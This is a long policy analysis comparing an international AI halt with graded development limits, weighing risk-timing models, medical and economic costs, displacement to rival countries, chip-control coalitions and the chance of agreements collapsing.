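Under MIRI's beliefs, Bostrom's model favors a long delay. If the risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 36 years, or 97 years at a 3% discount rate. This is close to MIRI's expectation that a halt could last for decades. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% should launch at once unless safety research is very fast. The model therefore supports halting AI for a sufficiently pessimistic person, although it is often taken as a case against a halt.

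### Objections to the model

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that the simple model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call that plan monstrous. The gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about what comes later, because the survivors of the plan could rebuild.

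Bostrom replied that his simple model shows when launching raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. Both replies are reasonable, but the first means that the 97% figure cannot justify a launch without a further argument about which risks people may impose on one another.

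The surgery analogy obscures this problem, because a heart patient agrees to the operation and risks only their own life. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom thinks the decision to build superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom replied in the discussion that an analysis of people's interests can inform a decision no matter who makes it.

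People's interests also conflict. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's formula a person with eight years left to live would prefer a launch at a risk of 54%, while a person with 60 years left would wait until the risk reached 13%. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people think this way. He expects most would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years.

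The result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. Another reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the best wait was at least 28 years in every case where research made any progress. Bostrom regards the interests of living people as one part of a larger moral view, and he argues that governments come closer to serving current citizens than to serving all possible future people.

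Several readers complained that Bostrom had neglected ordinary medicine. If other treatments greatly extended life, people would have time to wait. Bostrom does calculate what would happen if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. With a system ready today and a risk of 80%, the best pause would grow from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 with a lower discount rate. Even before the treatments arrived, if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, many could expect to live through a 50-year delay. But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and the readers are right that he in effect sets the chance at zero in his main tables. He replied that progress against aging has so far been slow.

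The best wait gets shorter each year as long as safety research keeps reducing the risk. This answers the worry that a three-year wait would be renewed every year, and the launch would never come, because people would still have 40 years left on average. If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, it will be 45% next year, and the best wait will have shrunk from 9.4 years to 8.4. The real danger is that people ignore their own plan, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, in Bostrom's comparison. Each new group of leaders might also be healthy enough to prefer leaving the launch to their successors.

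### How much medicine a halt would give up

In Bostrom's tables, medicine usually stands still until the launch, and death rates then drop immediately. In practice, medicine would keep improving before the launch, and death rates would take time to fall afterward. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would still allow existing models and specialized medical systems.

Such systems have begun to produce useful results, though these are a long way from a cure for aging. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to results from 2025. Researchers also reported results that year from a trial of rentosertib, a drug discovered with AI's help to treat a fatal lung disease. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on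 a placebo lost some. The rentosertib trial had only 71 patients, however, and finding more cancers does not always save lives.

A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution*, a blog post about the benefits lost by delaying AI, thinks a cure for cancer does not require general AI and sees a middle ground between racing ahead and stopping. The commenter also points out that medicine already accepts this kind of delay. Drug trials keep treatments from some patients who would have benefited, because releasing untested drugs would do more harm.

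If specialized AI and ordinary research raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the best wait would grow from 9.4 years to about 12.7 for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Moderate medical progress during a halt therefore makes waiting easier to justify, but nowhere near many decades of it at that level of risk.

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of general AI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need years of trials and then have to reach patients around the world. Cures from a superintelligence might face some of the same delays. This would not greatly reduce the lives lost to a halt, because patients would still get a cure a year later if it were discovered a year later, even if it took ten years to reach them.

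Graded limits have a medical advantage that Bostrom omits by assuming a single launch date. Under Plan A, AI matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s, several years before superintelligence. If some of those systems worked on medicine, patients could benefit during the long pause. MIRI's ceiling would rule out such general AI until the halt ended.

Counting deaths gives a rough idea of how much safer than graded limits a halt would have to be. If a halt delayed the cures by ten years more than graded limits did, about 620 million people would die in the meantime, or nearly 8% of the world's population. Greenblatt puts the risk under strong international cooperation at 7%, so on that estimate even a halt that removed all the danger would lead to slightly more deaths than it prevented. If the halt delayed the cures by 30 years more, about 23% would die. That is more than the 15% risk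 Kokotajlo expects under Plan A but less than Lifland's 28%. On Lifland's estimate, such a halt could still save lives if it left a risk of less than about 6%. Better medicine during the halt would reduce how much safer it had to be, and counting future generations would reduce this much further.

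## Economic losses and what they are worth

Restraining AI would cause three kinds of economic loss, which people often treat as one. Share prices and investment would fall immediately. Over the next few years, customers would go without services they would have bought. And the faster growth that stronger AI might bring would be delayed by decades or never happen. The first loss would attract the most attention, but the third would be by far the largest if the optimists about AI are right.

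### What a pause would do to share prices

In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, who writes the investment blog Bayesian Investor, modeled how an international AI pause would affect the stock market. In his scenario, job losses and alarming accidents persuade governments to act in late 2027. For two years from the start of 2028, an international agency holds AI progress to about a fifth of its normal speed, and companies cut their spending on training by 90%. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, immediately falls by 27.8%, or about $20 trillion. A year later it is still down 17.6%. The leading AI developers lose 69% of their value and chipmakers 56%. Companies outside AI lose 12% but recover almost completely within the year.

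In McCluskey's model, the length of the pause makes little difference to the index, which falls by 27.5% with a one-year pause and 29.6% with a four-year pause. This is because McCluskey assumes that after any pause, regulators would hold AI to half its unregulated rate of progress, and that investors would take this into account from the first day. AI revenue in 2040 is $26 trillion with a two-year pause and $200 trillion without it, but the two years themselves account for only about 0.3% of the revenue lost by then. The model therefore mainly estimates how a lasting slowdown would affect share prices.

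Its baseline is very optimistic, with AI industry revenue of $200 trillion, more than the size of today's world economy. McCluskey assumes that by 2028 investors would expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040 if nobody intervened, and that AI shares would not be overpriced before the pause. If AI shares are already in a bubble, part of the fall would happen even without a pause. McCluskey calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary. Varying the assumptions about how central AI is to the economy and how much of its value depends on training new models produces falls of between 18.9% and 35.9%.

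A loss of share value also differs from a loss of welfare. Share prices reflect expected profits, and when they fall, existing factories and AI models still work. Some of the lost profits would have come at the expense of other people, such as competitors and workers whom AI would have replaced. But profits also leave out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. McCluskey's model also includes no benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, which would presumably hurt shareholders too.

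### What AI has added to the economy so far

A crash would still hurt people who own no shares, because shareholders who feel poorer spend less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the size of this effect. He estimates that building data centers had raised US output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% when the accompanying stock market boom is included.

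These numbers are surprisingly small for an industry that spends about $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment. Furman assumes 75% of the extra investment goes to imports, which don't add to US output. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that AI investment in 2025 contributed less to US growth once they subtracted imports. The boom also raises interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing.

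If the construction boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's model implies that US growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. The slowdown would be unpleasant but well short of a recession. Furman cautions that this is only one model, and it covers only the United States. A worldwide halt would also hurt the foreign companies that make most of the equipment.

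Those estimates cover spending but leave out any increase in what workers can produce. So far that increase is hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is more skeptical. In the year to early 2026, output per hour rose by about 2.5%, but a measure that removes the effect of using workers and equipment more intensively rose by just 0.07%.

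Furman is more hopeful. According to Feng (2026), in the Chinese article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, and he expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%. Perhaps one company in ten has learned to use AI well. He believes the gains would continue even if models stopped improving, since people use only a fraction of what the models can already do. If so, a halt would reduce growth less in its first years than one might expect.

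But output figures may understate what customers would lose. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites research that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. In Gan's slowdown scenario, customers would lose 4% to 13% of five years of AI services. A halt would let them keep today's services but not get the better ones that would have followed.

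### The growth that stronger AI might bring

Some opponents of a pause argue that AI will account for nearly all growth once it can do most human work, including research. They conclude that halting AI would then halt most technological progress, and they compare this to pausing electricity in 1880.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how US businesses would have fared if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. They find that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labor and capital, would not have happened. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The estimate relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks companies automated and when, a step Jones and Tonetti call heroic. A halt would also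 be less drastic than the freeze they model, because companies could still apply existing AI to new tasks.

The same paper gives a reason to expect the gains from stronger AI to come slowly. In its model, every task is essential, so even if machines did all tasks but one infinitely well, output would still be limited by how much people could do of the last one. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

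Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that automation will happen much earlier than this. At the other extreme, Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. They also cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7 points. In a survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports the growth they would expect in that case.

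| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year added to productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year added |
| Furman | Productivity growth of about 2.5% a year |
| Surveyed economists, if AI progress is rapid | GDP growth of 3.5% by 2050 |
| Surveyed AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | GDP growth of 5.3% by 2050 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | GDP growth of 13% by 2040 |
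| McCluskey | GDP growth of at least 30% by 2040 |

The gap between these forecasts becomes large as growth compounds. Compared with growth of 2% a year, a decade of 3.5% growth leaves an economy 16% larger, and a decade of 30% growth leaves it 11 times as large.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the large gains from AI but may bring the risks forward. AI has to automate nearly everything before growth takes off, but an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

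### How much risk growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) finds that how much danger people should accept to become richer depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as they get richer. Economists represent this with a number called γ (gamma). When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

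In Jones's first model, society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year brings 10% growth and a small chance of extinction. It is worth continuing as long as

Yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

Here the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, because US agencies usually value a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. If the risk is 1% a year, the risk times this value starts at 6%, which is below the 10% threshold, so society should run the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and society should stop running the AI when it is worth 10.

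If γ is 1, society should stop the AI after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead, the left side starts at 12% and society should never turn the AI on, for either value of γ.

The reason for this sensitivity is easiest to see when γ is 2. With today's average US consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life at consumption c is then

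7 − 1/c

A year at today's standard of living is worth 6 units of utility, and a year of infinite wealth is worth 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore improve life by only a sixth, which does not justify a large risk of dying.

The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich ones. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. This person should accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth, compared with about 1.7% for the average American. A worldwide halt would therefore be a greater sacrifice for poor countries, at least if AI's benefits reached them.

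Jones's second model involves a single choice between using AI and never using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Using AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and the table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
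| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or more, infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does, so an optimist like McCluskey should not accept much more risk than Jones does. Slower growth would justify less risk. If AI raised growth only to 3.5%, the same formula would put the highest acceptable risk at about 2% when γ is 2 and 9% when γ is close to 1.

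Longer lives raise the acceptable risk from AI much more than greater wealth does, because avoiding death from disease and avoiding death from AI are the same kind of benefit. Caring more about the future can even increase the acceptable risk. With a very low discount rate, infinite wealth and a halved death rate, the acceptable risk is 91% when γ is 2. Without the improvement in health, it falls to 3.1%. The 91% comes partly from assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so that longer lives also make the population grow faster permanently. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, where AI doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk is at most 50%.

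Jones prefers values of γ above 1, which cap the value of wealth, partly because a value of 1 or less would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite wealth. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, cites Trammell's point that technology creates new things to buy, which is a reasonable objection to this cap. An infinitely rich person today can live better than an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago, so the 7 in the formula might rise with progress. Jones also notes that the model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people.

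### What a delay costs in the same model

Houlden extends Jones's first model to allow for ordinary growth and pauses. If the economy can grow by 2% a year without AI, society has less reason to accept AI's risks. When γ is close to 1 and the risk is 1% a year, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Houlden also tests a six-month pause when AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, but in most of the cases tested it does slight harm. In Houlden's original calculations of the best pause length, pausing was worthwhile only if safety research was quick and either extra wealth kept much of its value or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for these calculations. In the corrected version, pausing is worthwhile in some cases where it was not in the original.

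A simple way to extend Jones's second model to delays is to assume that the economy grows by 2% a year during the delay and by 10% afterwards. The next table gives the share of a good future's value that people lose by waiting (δ in the expected-value formula). A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least that many percentage points.

| Delay | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 2, and AI halves the death rate |
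|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 6% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 30 years | 16% | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14% |
| Forever | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 29% |

When γ is 2 and AI does nothing for health, a ten-year delay loses only 1.6% of the value, because people keep getting richer during the delay and already have most of what wealth can give them. Even this estimate is based on far more growth from AI than most economists expect.

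### How much to spend on safety

A government can also spend money directly on AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much of its income society should spend on making AI safer. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its 2020 output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a person's 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000, more than a year's output per person.

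In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed. Society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today, and giving some weight to one future generation raises the recommended spending to 29.5%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how much spending reduces it. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

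These amounts are comparable to what the economy might lose in a halt. If AI would have raised growth from 2% to 3.5%, a ten-year halt would leave the economy about 8% smaller on average over the decade. In Jones's main example, it would be worth spending twice that to remove a third of a 1% risk. This comparison somewhat understates the loss from a halt, since the economy would still be behind when the ten years ended. Someone who thinks money can make AI safe would also rather spend it on research under graded limits. The case for a halt rests on the risk that spending cannot remove, which is half of the total in Jones's example.

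### Which losses only a halt would cause

Any serious slowdown would probably lower share prices. In McCluskey's model, prices fall because investors expect slower progress for years, and Plan A would give them good reason to expect that. The index falls by 24.5% even with lighter regulation after the pause that allows 75% of the unregulated rate of progress. A licensing scheme that rarely delayed a model should do much less damage.

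Investment would suffer more under a halt. The supply of chips keeps growing throughout Plan A, so companies would go on building data centers. Under MIRI's draft, they would no longer need the capacity they are building for training stronger models.

A halt might be better for customers at first. It would free the computing power that companies use for training, and McCluskey expects the resulting lower prices to increase the use of existing models. Under learn-then-replay, customers get no AI services for 30 months. Customers would be better off under graded limits once those limits allowed better models onto the market.

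Unlike graded limits, a long halt would also give up the growth that AI above the halt's ceiling would bring. Under Plan A, faster growth could start in the mid-2030s, while under MIRI's draft it might not start for decades. Suppose graded limits delay that growth by ten years and leave a 15% risk, Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A, while a halt delays it by 30 years. Given the losses in the table of delays, and leaving enforcement aside, the halt has the higher expected value if it brings the risk below about 13% when γ is 2, or below 5% when γ is close to 1. If γ is 2 but AI would also halve the death rate, the halt has to bring the risk below 7%. So for anyone who thinks wealth matters much less to people who already have plenty, lost growth alone is a weak objection to a halt, and the lives AI might save are a much stronger one.

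## Displacement to less cautious developers and the collapse of agreements

A restriction on AI that covers only some developers may lead to displacement, in which unrestricted and less cautious developers build the models that the restricted ones would have built.

In the expected-value formula, displacement mainly affects π, the chance of catastrophe. Some of that chance comes from the developers a policy restricts and the rest from everyone else. A policy lowers π only if it removes more risk from the restricted developers than it adds elsewhere.

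Displacement can also lower V, the value of a future without a catastrophe, because it changes who ends up with the most powerful AI. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must lead in AI because the Chinese government is the most able to use AI to cement authoritarian rule. Anthropic, as an American AI company, has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But anyone who shares the worry should support a policy that hands the lead to China only if it also makes a catastrophe much less likely.

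### Who stops and who carries on

How much displacement a halt causes depends on who takes part.

| Who halts | Who can carry on | How long they need to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its rivals at home and abroad | Often a few months |
| The United States | China | About a year |
| A coalition that includes the United States and China | Other countries and secret projects | Probably many years, if the coalition controls the chips |
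| Nearly all countries | Secret projects | Depends on how much computing power they can hide |

A company that halts alone mostly changes which company leads, which is why Anthropic gave up its promise to do so. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could instead agree on a maximum level of risk, once they all trust the same assessors. Each would then have a reason to hold back as long as the others did. The group calls such a deal very fragile, because if one company left, the others could start racing again.

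A halt by the United States alone would last longer but has the same weakness. MIRI concedes that a halt by only the leading country would most likely be insufficient, because the country in second place would catch up and keep going. The objection that China would win is therefore strong against an American halt, but it doesn't apply to MIRI's proposal, under which China would stop too.

### How long an American lead would last

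The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. Other measurements from 2026 are roughly consistent. Most compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a broad index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

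The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. The US government's evaluator, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

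These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the real lead could be longer or shorter. If the lead is about three months, the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted development is probably too long.

That estimate is longer than the lead itself because followers copy. They can train their models on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation, and they can adopt or steal the leader's algorithms. Once the leader stops, they have less and less left to copy, and have to cover the last stretch with their own research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this in a formula:

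Months to catch up = ln(1 + u) / d

Here d is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's speed of progress from copying to its speed from its own research at the time of the halt. If the lead is six months and catching up takes 12 months, u is about 3.9, so copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress then. Gan infers this from the AI Futures Project's guesses, and nobody has measured it.

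In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned about this copying in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models work with, from American models since at least late 2024. This shows large-scale copying, but not what share of Chinese progress depends on it.

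The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disagrees. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, credits the leap in its previous model to its own architecture, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. But 佘 also describes a period of more than two months, after those defenses went up, when Chinese companies released little of note. One good model after that period doesn't show whether Chinese progress depends on distillation.

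The more China depends on copying, the more time an American pause gains, because slowing the United States then slows China as well. Gan keeps the six-month lead and varies the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. At 81%, the follower takes 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. At 41% it takes 7.6 months, and with no copying it takes six. People who think highly of Chinese research should therefore expect less from an American pause than people who think it is mostly copied.

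Better security would lengthen the lead. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet keep out foreign spies, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost at once. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when superhuman AI arrives. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying raises the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15.

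### When only one country slows down

Gan's earlier comparison of pacing rules covered only one country. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a rival that starts six months behind, races throughout and learns about safety half as fast. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe before one of them builds AI that beats top human experts.

| Rule in the leading country | Total risk | Caused by the leader | Caused by the rival |
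|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Compute floors, 5% for capabilities and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Compute floors, 0.85% for capabilities and 25% for safety | 67% | 4% | 64% |
| Only older models allowed in AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

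Displacement does the most harm under the last two rules. Both looked mildly helpful in Gan's earlier comparison, which counted only the danger from the leader, but they are worse than doing nothing once a rival is included. They slow the leader late, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the rival catch up at high capability. The leader then faces months of danger from two countries instead of one.

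Extreme restraint has a similar effect. If the leader used less than 0.85% of its computing power on capabilities, it would lose its lead. At exactly 0.85%, the total risk is 67%, and nearly all of it comes from the rival. A permanent American halt would be an even more extreme restraint. A one-year pause does far better, because the leader uses the time for safety work and returns to full speed before the rival passes it.

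In Gan's main version, even the best purely American policy leaves a 29% risk. This version optimistically assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either reaches the top-expert level, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If the rival's development continues regardless, the risk is 94% with the one-year pause and 99% at full speed.

The rival's carelessness is also an assumption. If the rival learned about safety as fast as the leader, the 94% would fall to 62%. If it instead learned more slowly but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the figure would fall to 47%. A country that slows down therefore has a reason to publish its safety research. Another possible benefit of acting alone, according to the AI Futures Project, is that China might follow an American example because it wants safe AI too.

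### A coalition that controls the chips

MIRI responds to the displacement concern by arguing that a halt does not need every country to join, because a coalition could keep the rest of the world from building superintelligence by controlling the hardware.

The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to make this plausible. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. China is trying to reproduce each step, but its progress is slow. MIRI concludes that if China, the United States and their close allies acted together, no outside country could realistically produce the most advanced chips. The chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear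 out.

Outsiders could still try to rent computing power or hire experts. Members would therefore check how customers, including those connecting from abroad, used the chips in members' declared facilities. They would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help with banned research anywhere. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring. Those that stayed out would face trade restrictions and, as a last resort, the use of force.

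An agreement to halt or limit AI development would work much better if China joined. A coalition of America's allies could slow China's chip supply, but China already has many chips and strong companies, so the coalition would face much the same race as the United States would alone. Small countries are a lesser problem because they could not easily build a large computing cluster, though they could raise the coalition's expenses and shelter researchers who had moved abroad.

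The United States and China might not keep cooperating on a halt. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the halt to military alliances between enemies who faced a greater threat, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The essay's seven examples show that rivals can cooperate, but none lasted more than about ten years, and a halt might have to last for decades. The allies could also see their enemy, while many leaders still doubt that superintelligence is a threat. MIRI expects the threat to become clearer with time.

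### Secret projects and cheaper algorithms

Chip controls also have to stop members from cheating. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. An American project could probably hide a similar amount. The author estimates a chance of around 20% that a secret project overtakes those operating under the deal, or comes close enough to force the other members to respond.

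A secret project with 0.5% of the world's computing power would have very little, but better algorithms would let it do more with that share. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in just under five years the project could match what all of the world's computing power could do at the start of the halt. A halt of several decades would therefore fail unless it also slowed the improvement of algorithms.

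MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to make secret projects harder, since a secret project would have to discover better algorithms by itself as well as use them. MIRI admits that research outside the coalition might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing power, though it thinks a country with few chips would need many years to do so.

Plan A goes the other way and publishes nearly all research, so that outsiders can check whether development is safe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates what this gives away:

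| How the deal handles research | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors see the code and publish edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors say almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

Plan A is meant to limit the leakage by getting more of its progress from computing power, which inspectors can guard, and less from algorithms. Even so, on these numbers secret projects are a bigger worry under Plan A than under a halt that successfully suppresses research. But such a halt also keeps outsiders from judging whether anyone has solved alignment.

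A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed keeping advanced research secret by confining it to vetted people, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another asked what would happen if those people discovered how to run a superintelligence on very little hardware. Both governments would know the method, and each could use it without the other noticing. The first commenter agreed that this would be very bad news and valued secrecy only for the delay. A halt that relies on counting chips would fail if such a method were found, so it has to prevent the discovery altogether.

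### What to do with a deal that may not last

Agreements can also fail without secret cheating. Lifland thinks an international deal to slow or pause AI has a 35–40% chance of failing within five years. In about half of those cases the deal would dissolve, and in the rest it would survive but lose most of its force. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of failure within ten years at about 48%. Together, these estimates imply that a deal that survives its first five years has only a 13–20% chance of failing in the next five.

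The risk that a deal will collapse is Lifland's main reason for preferring Plan A, which lets AI improve during the deal, to Plan S, which first stops it for at least three to five years. If the deal broke down after three years under Plan S, the world would have gained three years of research with roughly the AI it started with. Under Plan A, researchers would have had better AI to study and to help with their work, and governments might have used it to make better decisions. Lifland wants to get as much safety work as possible out of each year if time is likely to run out.

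*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* agrees that how people use a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. It estimates a 95% chance of a great future if the world carries out Plan A well for ten years, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown that harshly limits computing power and doesn't exempt safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. The crude slowdown is a poor stand-in for Plan S, which could exempt safety research. The 95% also assumes good execution, so it leaves out much of what could go wrong.

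Lifland accepts that regulators are less likely to botch Plan S, so the disagreement has a fairly simple structure. Plan A is riskier while the deal holds, and Lifland hopes it is safer after a collapse. Let q be the chance of collapse, and suppose it is the same under both plans. Plan A then has the lower overall risk if

q × (risk Plan A saves after a collapse) > (1 − q) × (risk Plan A adds while the deal holds)

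Suppose Plan A carries ten percentage points more risk than Plan S while the deal holds. If the probability of collapse, q, is 40%, Plan A must be more than 15 points safer after a collapse to be the safer plan overall, which is imaginable. If q is 10%, it must be more than 90 points safer, which is close to impossible. Lifland similarly thinks that if collapse were very unlikely, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better.

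Critics doubt that Plan A would be safer than Plan S if the agreement collapsed. If it broke down around the fifth year, once AI had reached expert level, companies would resume racing from just below superintelligence, whereas under Plan S they would still have a long way to go. One critic also doubts that the extra AI would help alignment research much, because current AI is good at tasks that were never the bottleneck. Another reader worried that, if research had been published and China was level with the United States, a collapse would leave dozens of companies able to build superintelligence instead of one.

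The same critic thinks Plan A might make a collapse more likely, because "train nothing new" is an obvious place to stop and everyone can see when somebody has broken the rule. Once the parties agree to relax it, they have to negotiate every further step, and each step is as easy to defend as the last. Lifland guesses that Plan S is more likely to collapse, since better AI could help inspectors verify the deal. He is not confident, because progress in AI might also upset the balance between the parties.

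Under Plan A, the benefit of better AI and the danger of being closer to superintelligence both grow with time, so the two plans would be fairly similar if the deal collapsed early. They differ most if it fails around the fifth year or later, which is less likely by Lifland's numbers. The choice between them then depends on whether alignment research had kept up with capability, which the two sides already disagree about for other reasons.

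### The compute overhang

The compute overhang, which Plan A calls dry tinder, makes a collapse even more dangerous. Companies could suddenly use all the chips that had piled up during the deal, and AI might improve much faster than if there had never been a deal.

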